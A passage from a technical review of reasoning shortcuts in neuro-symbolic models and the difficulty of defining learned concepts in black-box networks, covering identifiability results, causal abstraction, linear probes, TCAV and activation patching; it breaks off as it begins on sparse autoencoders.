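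The appendix resolves the discrepancy. Its counts come from an extension of countrss, the tool that Bortolotti and colleagues built for rsbench. The extension also allows the two predicted digits to swap places, which doubles every total. The figures also fit only if the row labelled 4 refers to four digits, 0 to 3. Four digits allow 16 parity-preserving and 16 parity-reversing maps, and doubling 32 gives 64. One of these is the intended map, so the appendix lists 63 shortcuts. The numbers below come from an exact enumeration of the same class of maps. They agree to within about six per cent with the appendix's figures, many of which are solver estimates.

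| Digits | Ordinary shortcuts | Joint shortcuts | Joint shortcuts, ignoring unused rule entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 11 | 384 | 12 |
| 0 to 3 | 63 | 110,592 | 120 |
| 0 to 4 | 359 | 115,834,880 | 1,480 |
| 0 to 7 | 262,143 | about 5 × 10²⁰ | about 4 million |

The usually quoted comparison of 64 with 100,000 therefore applies to the digits 0 to 3. For the digits 0 to 4, the figures are 359 and about 116 million.

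Most of the difference comes from parts of the rule that the model never uses. If an extractor outputs only two values for four digits, it uses four of the 16 entries in the truth table. The other 12 can be anything, so the count includes 2¹² = 4,096 versions of the model that behave identically unless someone overwrites a concept with a value the extractor never produces. The last column counts each such group of versions once, and for four digits it shows 120 joint shortcuts against 63 ordinary ones. The ratio still grows with more digits, reaching about 17 for eight. Learning the rule therefore makes the task more ambiguous, but by much less than the full counts suggest.

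### When labels still determine the concepts

Some tasks have no joint shortcuts. Suppose the same extractor reads two digits, the label is their sum, and every pair occurs in training. If the extractor merged 3 and 7, the model would give 3 + 3 and 3 + 7 the same answer, and one of them would be wrong. Each digit must therefore get its own value. Because training covers every pair, the labels then determine every entry of the rule, and only the names of the digits remain arbitrary.

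Bortolotti and colleagues prove an identifiability theorem for such cases. As in the fixed-rule theorem, they assume extrapolability, determinism and extremality (the condition on hedging between concepts that imply different labels). Under these assumptions, if there are no deterministic joint shortcuts, every model that attains the maximum likelihood has the intended semantics.

When there are at least two concepts, the count can be zero only if the extractor is restricted or there is extra supervision. An unrestricted extractor can scramble the concept vectors in any one-to-one way, and the learned rule can unscramble them. There are always some scramblings that mix concepts, as in the XOR example where one unit outputs the answer. Neither a more specific rule nor more labelled data can rule them out.

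Extremality is also harder to guarantee when the inference layer is learned. With a fixed rule, a developer can choose a layer that satisfies extremality, but whether a learned layer does depends on its weights. Many bottleneck models end in a softmax, which turns scores into probabilities that never quite reach 1, so they can only approach the perfect fit that the theorem requires. Bortolotti and colleagues checked one such model after training it on digit addition. Extremality held for 95% of the pairs of concept vectors with different labels, and the largest violation was about 0.001 in probability. This is reassuring for addition, which the model had learned well, but it doesn't establish that extremality holds for other tasks.

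The proof appears to have a gap when the rule is symmetric, because it assumes that only one remapping fits a given learned rule. This is false for XOR. Suppose that a network processes each bit separately and that both bits in an input are always in the same ink. An extractor that keeps black bits and flips blue ones would always lead to the right label, but the meaning of each unit would change with the ink. The count omits this solution because α averages over inks and is therefore a mixture of two acceptable remappings. Extremality doesn't exclude it either, since both readings imply the same label. The theorem therefore seems to need a further condition, such as that only one remapping fits each rule, which is true of digit addition.

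### Which concepts count as the true ones

All of these results assume a list of true concepts, each with a finite set of values, and a bottleneck with one unit per concept that can take the same number of values as that concept. Bortolotti and colleagues do not require any particular list. They note that several lists at different levels of detail may suit the same task, and that a finer list may increase the number of joint shortcuts.

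In the digit-parity task, a model can report whether each digit is odd or even and then correctly compute whether the sum is odd. If the true concepts are the ten digits, this model has merged them and has a joint shortcut, but if they are "odd" and "even", its extractor and rule are exactly right. The labels don't determine which list is correct, because the label can be computed equally well from either. The choice depends on what people want to use the concepts for.

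A designer who trains on labels alone has to choose the size of the bottleneck without knowing which list of concepts it should match. Marconato and colleagues describe the case where the learned and true concepts belong to different spaces as "open and so far unexplored", and they expect it to make shortcuts more common. A model might spread one true concept over several units, or use fewer units than there are true concepts and adapt its rule to fit. Researchers would then need a different version of intended semantics, because reordering cannot match two lists of different lengths one to one.

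## Theory: why the definition does not carry over to a black-box network

A concept bottleneck model has a layer of units reserved for concepts, even when it is trained on labels alone, so an engineer can ask what each unit stands for. A black-box network has neither a layer reserved for concepts nor a component designed to apply a rule to them.

The definition is difficult to apply to a network that outputs only "stop" or "go" because it has no concept outputs to check. A single network can have such outputs. One standard neuro-symbolic method, the *semantic loss*, trains one network to output both concepts and labels, and penalizes concepts that are inconsistent with the correct label under the rule. After training, the network predicts labels directly and developers can discard the rule. Marconato and colleagues note that deterministic reasoning shortcuts behave essentially the same way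 in this model as in models with a separate inference layer. The network's "pedestrian" output is still right or wrong for every image, whatever happens inside the network.

### What becomes of each condition

Under the fixed-rule definition, a concept remapping α is a reasoning shortcut if it is not the identity, the network could learn an extractor that produces it, and the inference layer β maps the remapped concepts to the correct labels on the training support. None of these conditions keeps its meaning in a black-box network.

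The condition about the extractor assumes that we know where the extractor ends. A network with L layers computes h(x) = h_L(… h_2(h_1(x)) …), and we can cut it after any layer ℓ:

h(x) = β_ℓ(f_ℓ(x)),

where f_ℓ is everything before the cut and β_ℓ is everything after it. A ten-layer network has nine such cuts, all of which describe the same computation. The choice of cut can decide the verdict. Just before the output, the activations may carry little beyond the label, so many accurate driving networks would appear to have merged pedestrians with red lights. Near the input, the activations still carry almost everything in the image, so hardly any network would. In the neuro-symbolic car, the traffic rule determines where to cut.

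The identity condition does not apply even if we agree on a cut. In a neuro-symbolic predictor, α(g) is an average of predicted concept values. In a black-box network, it is an average of activations, which is a list of real numbers. For scenes that contain only a pedestrian, it might be (0.3, −1.2, 2.7). This does not equal "pedestrian = 1, red light = 0", but it is not a misreading of it either. Because α goes from concept vectors to lists of real numbers, it makes no sense to ask whether it is the identity. If we applied the condition anyway, every accurate network would have a shortcut, including one whose activations distinguish all the scenes perfectly. The counting formula also fails, because there are infinitely many ways to assign lists of real numbers to four scenes.

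The label condition, β(α(g)) = β*(g), restricts the concepts of a neuro-symbolic predictor because people fix β in advance. In a black-box network, β_ℓ is whatever the later layers compute. Since β_ℓ(f_ℓ(x)) is the network's output, the condition only requires the network to give correct labels in training, and every accurate network does this, however its hidden layers work.

Using averages also creates a technical problem. With probabilistic logic, averaging the concept probabilities and then applying the rule gives the same result as applying the rule to each input and then averaging. This is generally not true of a network's later layers. The average of two activation vectors may be a vector that no image produces, so the resulting output is little evidence of how the network handles images.

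### Four hidden layers that all solve XOR

The two-bit XOR task illustrates the remaining question. A network receives images of two bits and must report whether they differ. Four possible hidden layers all allow the right answer.

| Hidden layer | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | Best guess of the first bit is right in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both bits | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 4 of 4 cases |
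| Both bits flipped | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 4 of 4 cases |
| Sum of the bits | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 of 4 cases |
| XOR of the bits | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 of 4 cases |

The later layers can compute the XOR from the bits or the flipped bits. Given the sum, they only have to check whether it equals 1, and given the XOR, they can copy it.

The layers differ in how much information they keep about the first bit. Flipping loses none, because anyone who knows about the flip can undo it. A sum of 0 means that the first bit is 0, and a sum of 2 means that it is 1. A sum of 1 occurs for two inputs, one with each value of the first bit, so any guess is right for only one of them. The sum therefore allows a correct guess for three of the four inputs. The XOR gives no information about the first bit, because each of its values occurs once with a first bit of 0 and once with a first bit of 1. If all four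 inputs are equally common, the layers carry 1, 1, ½ and 0 bits of information about the first bit.

If these layers were the concept units of a model with two binary concepts, the theory would classify each one. Two binary units can encode the sum, with one meaning "both bits are 1" and the other "at least one bit is 1", and the XOR of those units is still the right answer. The XOR layer needs only one unit, so the other can always be 0.

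| Concept units | XOR rule supplied | Rule learned |
|---|---|---|
| Both bits | Correct concepts | Intended semantics |
| Both bits flipped | Reasoning shortcut | Intended semantics |
| "Both are 1" and "at least one is 1" | Reasoning shortcut | Joint reasoning shortcut |
| 0 and the XOR | Reasoning shortcut | Joint reasoning shortcut |

None of these verdicts applies to a black-box network. One network could contain three of the layers, first the bits, then their sum, then their XOR. This would be a sensible way to solve the task, so it would be odd to conclude that the network has the right concepts at one depth and a shortcut at the next.

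Marconato and colleagues cite a distinction drawn by the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad in 1990. A system *discriminates* between horses and cats if it assigns them different symbols. It *identifies* them only if those symbols are the ones we mean by "horse" and "cat". A neuro-symbolic predictor with a reasoning shortcut discriminates well enough for its task but fails to identify the concepts. We can still ask whether a black-box network discriminates, and the last column of the first table covers that question. We can't ask whether it identifies concepts correctly, because it has no symbols that already have meanings.

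### Ill-defined is not the same as unidentifiable

A question is *unidentifiable* from some data if it has an answer that the data cannot determine. It is *ill-defined* if it has no answer until someone chooses a standard.

We cannot identify whether the neuro-symbolic car reads pedestrians as red lights from when it stops and goes. But the question has a definite answer, and a few hundred frames with annotated concepts would reveal it. For a black-box car, the question is ill-defined. The car correctly gives the same output for pedestrians and red lights, but whether it also confuses them internally depends on which layer we examine and what we count as confusion. An engineer could therefore have every weight, every activation and a full set of annotations and still be unable to answer the question.

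We can instead ask a well-defined question, such as whether a linear readout of layer 5 (a weighted sum of its activations with a threshold) can separate frames that contain only a pedestrian from frames that contain only a red light with 95% accuracy. Label accuracy does not answer this question, because two XOR networks can answer every input correctly while one retains both bits at a given layer and the other retains only their XOR. More informative data, such as concept annotations, can help with unidentifiability, but an ill-defined question stays ill-defined until we decide what to measure.

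### Supplying concepts and a readout from outside

An obvious repair is to make these decisions explicitly. We write down a list of concepts, pick a layer, and add a readout r that turns activations into concept values. This gives a new remapping:

α_r(g) = the average of r(f_ℓ(x)) over all inputs x whose ground-truth concepts are g.

It maps concept vectors to concept vectors (or mixtures of them), so we can again ask whether it is the identity. But the answer depends on r. If the hidden layer holds the flipped bits, the map is the identity when r flips them back, but it gets every bit wrong when r copies the units.

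Instead of picking r by hand, we could use annotated examples to find the best readout of a certain type, but the result then depends on the type. Take a hidden layer whose first unit is the first bit and whose second unit is the XOR of both bits. The second bit is the XOR of these two units, and no linear readout can compute an XOR. The best linear readout is right in three of the four cases, while a readout with a small hidden layer of its own can be right in all four. So how well this layer represents the second bit depends on how much computation we allow the readout to do.

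If every image produces a different activation vector, an unrestricted readout makes the test trivial, because it can recover anything that a person could recover from the image, including concepts that the network never uses. But requiring every concept to have its own unit is also unreasonable, because we would then fail a network that stores the sum and difference of two concepts, from which both are easy to recover.

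If a layer holds only the XOR, no readout can recover the first bit better than chance. This is the clearest sense in which a black-box network can have lost a concept, and it does not depend on the choice of readout. However, activations can take a very large number of values, and a trained network rarely discards information so completely.

The repair also leaves out the rule, because a readout may recover "pedestrian" perfectly from one layer even if later layers do not use that information. To test whether the network computes its answer from the concept, researchers must change the concept inside the network and see whether the answer changes according to the rule.

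### One network, many algorithms

*Causal abstraction* turns this idea into a test. Researchers propose an algorithm with intermediate variables, such as "find both bits, then take their XOR", and look for those variables in the network. They run the network on two inputs, say (0, 0) and (1, 0), and copy the part of the activations that is thought to encode the first bit from the (1, 0) run into the (0, 0) run. If the proposal is right, the answer should change from 0 to 1. The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of such swaps in which the network's answer matches the algorithm's.

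A variable need not have its own units, so researchers apply an *alignment map* before swapping and undo it afterwards. This map is an invertible function that expresses the layer in new coordinates. Most studies allow only linear maps, based on the hypothesis that networks encode concepts linearly, but the general definition of causal abstraction does not require the map to be linear.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without a limit the test becomes empty. Under five assumptions, any network that solves a task has a perfect alignment with any algorithm for that task:

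1. The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text and digital images are.
2. Every layer gives different activations for different inputs, so no information is lost.
3. At every layer, each possible output can be reached from some activation vector.
4. The network has enough layers and units, in a suitable order, to match the steps of the algorithm.
5. The network solves the task.

The theorem covers swaps of values that arise from actual inputs, the kind researchers normally make. The assumptions suggest why it holds. Each input produces distinct activations, so a sufficiently complicated map can in effect look up which input produced them. Every output is reachable, so the map can then send each swapped state to an activation vector that produces the answer the algorithm requires. Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting, and their proof does not guarantee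 that anyone could learn such a map from limited data. They acknowledge that some networks violate the assumptions. The XOR layer above violates them because it has only two values.

The theorem applies to reasoning shortcuts because a shortcut is itself an algorithm. For example, one algorithm for XOR finds the two bits, while another finds "both are 1" and "at least one is 1". The second would be a shortcut under a supplied rule. With unrestricted alignment maps, the same network implements both algorithms, so we cannot use the test to determine whether it reasons with the intended concepts.

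Sutter and colleagues also tested how easily such maps can be learned. In one task, the network receives four short vectors and must decide whether the statements "the first equals the second" and "the third equals the fourth" have the same truth value. They trained a small network to more than 99% accuracy and looked for algorithms that compute one or both of these equalities as intermediate steps. With linear maps, the match became much worse in the third layer, which would suggest that the variables are easier to find in earlier layers. With a flexible non-linear map, the match was nearly perfect in every layer. The most complex map scored over 80% on an untrained network with random weights.

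A third algorithm, which copies the first vector and then computes the answer in one step, stayed near 50% with every type of map. The theorem implies that a perfect map should exist, and Sutter and colleagues think their non-linear maps were too small to express it. So the problem is less extreme in practice than in theory, at least for maps of this size.

Their other task uses models from Pythia, a family of open language models, with between 31 million and 410 million parameters. A sentence such as "Ana and Ben went to the shop, and Ben gave a drink to" should continue with "Ana". The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second. Only the two largest models learned the task, yet non-linear maps aligned the algorithm perfectly with randomly initialised models of every size. In the largest model, a sufficiently complex map scored close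 to 100% throughout training, although the model began to solve the task only at around step 3,000.

A random network cannot be computing who gave what to whom in any useful sense, so the map must supply most of the computation. A possible remedy is to test the map on names that did not appear in its training data. The score on such names was low, which suggests that the map had partly memorised the names it was trained on. Linear maps also gave more sensible results, since their scores rose with the model's own performance and came close to perfect only at the end of training. Sutter and colleagues see this as intuitive support for linear encoding but say that they cannot justify the intuition formally. In some cases, the linear map scored higher than the model itself, so it may also have learned part of the task.

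The ambiguity does not depend on powerful maps. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR with two hidden layers of three units each, which is small enough to search almost exhaustively. They looked for *circuits*, parts of the network that still compute XOR when everything else is removed, and found 85 that made no errors. They then assigned logic gates such as AND and OR to each circuit's units in every way consistent with the activations, and found an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit. That makes about 45,500 explanations of a network with seven hidden and output units, counting swaps of 0 and 1 only once.

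They also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for places in the network that matched them under interventions. Both algorithms had perfect matches, 159 in total.

These totals overstate the disagreement about concepts. Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations, but a network may hold two copies of the same information. A circuit that works by itself also may not be the part the full network relies on. The perfect match with two different algorithms is stronger evidence of disagreement, because those algorithms use different intermediate concepts.

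As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the method that starts from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the one that starts from algorithms. No network had a unique explanation by the first method, and fewer than 2% had a unique match by the second. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but using more than four gates brought no clear further reduction. Multi-task training also reduces reasoning shortcuts under a fixed rule, presumably for a similar reason, since the same internal states have to serve several purposes.

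All of these networks are tiny. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger one to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Nobody can enumerate a large language model's explanations this way, so it is unknown whether the numbers would grow or shrink at that scale. The researchers also question whether a unique explanation is always necessary. An engineer who only wants to predict or control a network may be satisfied with any explanation that works. But the ambulance's designers want to know whether they can reuse a concept, so they can't treat two explanations with different concepts as interchangeable.

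### When outputs do determine a representation

There is also theory pointing the other way. For a large class of networks, the output probabilities determine the last hidden layer almost completely. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, consider models of the form

p(y | x) ∝ exp(f(x) · g(y)),

where f(x) is the last hidden layer, a list of M numbers, and g(y) is a list of M weights for label y. Most classifiers have this form, and so do language models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3, whose labels are the possible next tokens (words or pieces of words).

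Suppose that a second model, with f′ and g′, gives exactly the same probabilities for every input. Then the ratio of the probabilities of any two labels, y₁ and y₂, is the same in both models, and taking logarithms gives

(g′(y₁) − g′(y₂)) · f′(x) = (g(y₁) − g(y₂)) · f(x).

Each pair of labels gives one such equation. If M of them are independent in both models, solving for f′(x) gives f′(x) = A f(x), where A is an invertible matrix that is the same for every input. The two hidden layers are therefore equal up to an invertible linear transformation.

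This partly offsets the previous arguments. If a linear readout recovers "pedestrian" from one model's last hidden layer, a linear readout recovers it equally well from the other's. So if we fix that layer and use only linear readouts, the verdict is the same for every model with the same output probabilities.

The conditions are demanding, though. The models must agree on all probabilities, not just on the most likely label. The result does not cover earlier layers. It also needs at least M + 1 labels, which Roeder and colleagues call the *diversity condition*. With only "stop" and "go", M can be at most 1, and a one-number hidden layer is just a rescaled measure of how strongly the model favours stopping. ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, has 1,000 classes, which is enough for a last hidden layer of 768 units but not for one of 2,048. Both sizes are common. Language models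 usually have many more tokens than units, so they meet this requirement more easily.

A linear transformation can also mix concepts. Two models can be equivalent in this sense even if one has a unit for each of two bits and the other has units for their sum and difference. The theorem also compares the models only with each other. If one model merges pedestrians with red lights in its last layer, the other does too.

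Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process*, address this last gap by comparing a classifier with the factors that actually produced the data. They assume that each input comes from a hidden point z on a sphere, whose coordinates are the true factors of variation, and that different points always produce different inputs. Each class has its own direction v_c, and the points of that class are scattered around it with density proportional to

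exp(κ v_c · z),

where a larger κ means a tighter cluster. There must be sufficiently many classes, spread out well enough over the sphere. They prove that if a continuous network with a linear output layer minimises the usual classification loss, its last hidden layer is a linear function of z.

If the classes are equally common, Bayes' rule gives the probability of class c as exp(κ v_c · z) divided by the sum of the same expression over all classes. The classifier has the same form, with z as the hidden layer. The true factors would therefore make an optimal last layer, and an argument like that of Roeder and colleagues shows that other optimal layers can differ from it only by a linear transformation.

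This result does not conflict with the existence of reasoning shortcuts, because its assumptions rule out their cause. When the class directions are well spread out, moving z in any direction changes the probability of some class, so a classifier needs every factor to get the probabilities right. In XOR and in the driving task, several combinations of concepts lead to the same label, and a classifier can ignore the differences between them and still predict the label correctly. Two classes also provide only one useful direction, v₁ − v₂. The factors in the theorem are continuous quantities, such as size or position, rather than yes-or-no concepts.

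In simulations that met the assumptions, with five factors and 100 classes, a linear readout of the trained network explained 99.8% of the variation in the true factors. This fell to 82.1% with 20 factors, and to 65.5% with five factors and much tighter clusters. Violating the assumptions had little effect when the points followed a normal distribution (99.6%), but another distribution lowered the figure to 85.4%.

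Reizinger and colleagues then trained networks to recognise the category of objects in image collections with known factors, and read out factors that the category does not depend on. In one set of rendered scenes, the correlation between the true and predicted angle of the object was 0.93, compared with 0.04 for a linear readout of the raw pixels. For one position coordinate in a set of real photographs, the correlation was 0.71, compared with 0.44 from the raw pixels. So these classifiers retained a good deal of information that their labels did not require. But the comparison does not include untrained networks, so it is unclear how much of this comes from training rather than the architecture.

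The researchers used two standard classifiers to read out properties that people had annotated in ImageNet photographs. Most properties were readable at rates significantly above the 50% expected by chance, but brightness and darkness were also readable from untrained networks or from the raw image. The researchers note that the annotated properties are probably not the true factors behind the photographs. Readability significantly above chance would also be a very low standard for reusing a concept in a vehicle.

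### Concepts relative to an observer

All of these tests need a list of concepts that people supply. *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2023) proposes a causal framework for learning representations that humans can interpret, and its title sums up this dependence on people. The hidden layers for XOR show how the results change with what someone wants to know. If they want to know the first bit, the sum layer is right in three of four cases. If they want to know how many of the bits are 1, the sum layer is right in all four cases and the XOR layer in three. If they only want to know whether the bits differ, all four layers are right in every case.

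These observers agree on every measurement, but they have different vocabularies, and a hidden layer can align well with one and badly with another. Concept quality is therefore relative to a vocabulary, but it isn't arbitrary. An ambulance's designers have a good reason to require separate concepts for pedestrians and red lights, and once they have chosen a layer and a type of readout, a given network either meets that requirement or doesn't.

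Marconato and colleagues expect that their theory will need extending to cover networks like these. They note that classifiers and language models can make nearly the same predictions with dissimilar internal representations. They call this analogous to reasoning shortcuts and suggest that working out the exact connection may help research move beyond neuro-symbolic predictors. Theorems like those of Roeder and Reizinger give conditions under which the representations can differ only by a linear transformation. It is still an open problem what happens to the concepts when these conditions fail, as they do for a network with two labels and hundreds of hidden units.

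## Measurement: reading concepts out of a trained network

The most common way to read concepts out of a black-box network is to train a *probe*, a small classifier, on the network's activations while leaving the network unchanged. A probe can show that a layer contains information about pedestrians, but not that the network uses that information when it outputs "stop".

### From example images to a concept score

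A *concept activation vector* (CAV) is a direction in a layer's activations that represents a concept. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced CAVs together with TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), which measures how sensitive a label is to a concept. For the concept "pedestrian" and the label "stop", the steps are:

1. Collect one set of frames with pedestrians and another without.
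2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations in one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations.
4. Take the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the frames with pedestrians. This is the CAV, v.
5. For each frame x with the label "stop", compute the sensitivity S(x) = ∇h(a) · v. Here a is the layer's activation vector, h is the score that the later layers give to "stop", and ∇h(a) lists how fast that score rises with each unit.
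6. Report the share of these frames for which S(x) is positive. This is the TCAV score.

Suppose a layer has two units and v = (0.6, 0.8). If ∇h is (2, −1) for one frame, then S = 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so moving the activations slightly towards "pedestrian" would raise the score for "stop". If ∇h is (0.5, −1) for another frame, then S = 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.5, and the same move would lower the score. With only these two frames, the TCAV score would be 0.5.

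Any two sets of images produce some direction, even if no concept separates them. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure with different random images as the comparison set, typically 500 times, and keep the result only if the average score differs significantly from 0.5.

The classifier's accuracy on new images shows how well a linear classifier can decode the concept from the layer, and the TCAV score shows whether the label is sensitive to the direction the classifier found. A classifier might decode the weather accurately from a layer of a driving network even though moving the activations along the weather direction has no effect on the network's output for "stop".

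To check the sensitivity scores, Kim and colleagues trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions naming the object, which were wrong at a different rate for each network. The researchers then removed the captions and measured accuracy again, which showed roughly how much each network relied on the picture. The TCAV scores closely tracked this accuracy. For example, both the picture score and the accuracy without captions rose for cucumbers as the captions became less reliable.

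The score can still miss a concept on which the label depends completely, because it counts only the sign of each sensitivity. Suppose a layer holds two bits, a and b, and the later layers compute their XOR as a + b − 2ab. The sensitivity to a is 1 − 2b, which is +1 for the input (1, 0) and −1 for (0, 1), the two inputs with label 1. If these inputs are equally common, the TCAV score for a is 0.5, which the significance test treats as no effect. *α-TCAV* (2026) also finds that counting signs can give the score a large variance, which in some cases never vanishes.

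### Merged concepts can pass the test

The choice of comparison images matters especially when testing whether a network has merged two concepts. Suppose a layer consists of a single unit that is 1 if a frame contains a pedestrian or a red light, and 0 otherwise. An engineer compares frames with pedestrians to random frames without them, 10% of which contain a red light. A "pedestrian" probe that thresholds the unit classifies all the pedestrian frames and 90% of the others correctly, so its average accuracy is 95% even though the layer does not distinguish pedestrians from red lights. If the engineer instead compares frames that contain only a pedestrian with frames that contain only a red light, the accuracy falls to 50%.

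The TCAV score would not reveal the problem either, because both concepts would have the same CAV and "stop" would be sensitive to it. Kim and colleagues also describe a relative CAV, which uses examples of one concept as the comparison set for another. They use it for similar concepts such as dotted and striped textures, and it is also the right comparison for pedestrians and red lights.

### What the probe learns by itself

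A flexible probe, like the non-linear alignment maps that Sutter and colleagues tested, may compute much of the answer itself instead of reading it from the network. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this for ELMo, an early language model. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from ELMo's activations, choosing among 45 tags. For a *control task*, they gave each distinct word a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. Because these tags are unrelated to grammar, a probe can predict them only by recognising words and memorising their tags. *Selectivity* is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

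| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the large one could have done so mostly by memorising words. A high control score does not prove that it did. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, concludes that low selectivity does not settle the question.

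Comparing probes by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which layer appears to represent a concept best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word itself, which helps with both the linguistic task and the control task.

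### Layers, probe images and correlated concepts

Linear probes avoid some of this trouble, but their results still depend on choices unrelated to the network's training, such as which layer to probe. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) trained a network on generated images of coloured shapes and computed TCAV scores in several layers. Probes recognised the shapes with more than 93% accuracy in every layer. Yet for the label "solid red squares", the scores indicated that the concept "cross" had a positive influence in one layer and a negative influence in the next.

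Such contradictions are fairly common. Nicolson and colleagues checked whether each layer's score fell above or below the average for random directions. In 23% of concept-label combinations, at least a quarter of the layers disagreed with the rest, compared with 14% for a standard network trained on ImageNet photographs. They suspect that each layer represents a different aspect of the concept, and they recommend testing several layers.

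The images used to train the probe matter even more. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) computed CAVs for 32 concepts in one scene-classification network, once from each of two annotated photo collections, ADE20k and Pascal. The probes worked reasonably well on both, scoring an image with the concept higher than one without it about 92% of the time in ADE20k and 88% in Pascal. But the two CAVs for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.08, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

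Two nearly perpendicular directions can still sort images in much the same way if the activations vary little along the difference between them. But TCAV combines the direction itself with the gradient, so two equally accurate CAVs can give different sensitivities. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues more generally that predictive success does not establish which of these directions, if any, the network uses.

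Correlated concepts cause a different error. Nicolson and colleagues trained another network on images in which only triangles could be red. The label "striped triangles" depended only on texture and shape, but "red" also received a high TCAV score for it. The network made no mistakes on the 2,374 test images with striped triangles, so the researchers think it is unlikely to have used colour. This isn't conclusive, because using red as extra evidence of a triangle would not have caused errors when only triangles were red.

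Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, avoided this ambiguity by testing for something the network had never seen. They trained a skin-cancer classifier on ordinary photographs, then added an artificial microscope lens to some of the images used to examine it, more often when the image showed a melanoma. As the correlation between the lens and melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94, linear probes assigned more importance to the lens, up to 12% of the total across 18 concepts and classes. This is probably because the network's late layers encode melanoma, which a probe can use to predict the lens.

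ICON, the proposed alternative, estimates how much of a layer's variation each concept explains after accounting for the label and the other concepts. By this estimate, the lens always explained less than 1% of the variation in the last two layers. When two concepts overlap, ICON assigns the shared variation to the stronger one, a convention that could be wrong in a particular case.

*Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) shows why even perfect accuracy does not establish what a probe measures. Let T be 1 if a frame contains a pedestrian and 0 otherwise, and let N be 1 if it contains a crossing and 0 otherwise. Suppose one probe outputs T and another outputs T + 0.5N. The second outputs 1 or 1.5 for frames with a pedestrian and 0 or 0.5 for frames without one, so both probes separate the frames perfectly. However, painting over the crossing lowers the second probe's output by 0.5 and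 leaves the first probe's output unchanged.

Klein measured this effect in two language models of seven and nine billion parameters. In one test, Klein trained probes to recognise whether a restaurant review was positive about the service, using data in which opinions of service and food agreed 90% of the time. In one model, rewriting only the comments about food moved the "service" score by 54% to 83% of the gap between good and bad service, even though the probes were about equally accurate. When Klein removed the correlation from the probes' training data, the shift for the best probes fell to between 2% and 28%. An engineer who wants a probe for pedestrians therefore needs frames with empty crossings and frames with pedestrians away from crossings, as well as the more common combinations.

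### Changing a concept inside the network

To find out whether the network uses the information a probe finds, researchers have to change the activations and check whether the output changes accordingly. The sensitivity in TCAV measures how the later layers respond to a very small change along a direction, but that direction still comes from a probe, with all the problems above.

One approach is to remove a concept from the network and measure how its output changes. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this with properties such as part of speech, which they removed from the activations of BERT, another early language model. A probe's accuracy in predicting a property was not correlated with how much BERT's word predictions depended on it. Since removing anything may do some damage, they also removed the same number of randomly chosen directions for comparison.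 *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) distinguishes this control from Hewitt and Liang's, which checks the probe's capacity instead of the size of the change.

Failing to find an effect is harder to interpret. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) applied the same method to models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. Accuracy hardly changed even when the researchers tried to remove information about the correct answer. The models needed this information to answer correctly, so the procedure had probably removed too little of it. Networks can store the same information in several places, and the later layers may have used what was left.

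Another approach, *activation patching*, swaps activations between two runs of a network, as tests of causal abstraction do. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) combines patching with linear probes for the total count in a vision transformer that counts black shapes on a grid. This type of network splits an image into patches, keeps a separate list of activations for each, and makes its prediction from one additional summary list.

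| Location | Can a linear probe decode the count? | Does patching change the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Patches with shapes, middle layers | Weakly | Yes |
| Patches with shapes, final layers | Yes, over 90% accuracy | No |
| Summary, middle layers | Yes, about 90% accuracy | No |
| Summary, final layers | Yes | Yes |

The first row comes from an experiment with two images, one of a square and the other of the same square with a rectangle. Huang and Chang copied the square's middle-layer activations from the two-shape image into the one-shape image, and the answer changed from 1 to 2. Since the square was the same in both images, its activations must have carried information about the rest of the scene.

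In the second and third rows, the network ignored a change to information that a probe could read easily. This is the clearest evidence that a network does not necessarily use the information a probe can decode. The evidence that networks use information probes cannot decode well is weaker. Only 750 of the dataset's 1,000 images were used for training, while each list has 768 activations, so a linear probe trained on more images might have done better in the middle layers. The study also covers only one network and 20 pairs of images, and patching often restored only part of the count in images with three or four shapes.

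### Sparse autoencoders

All of these methods start from a list of concepts, so they can't find a concept that nobody thought to test. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) does not need a list. It is a second network that learns to approximate each activation vector h as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

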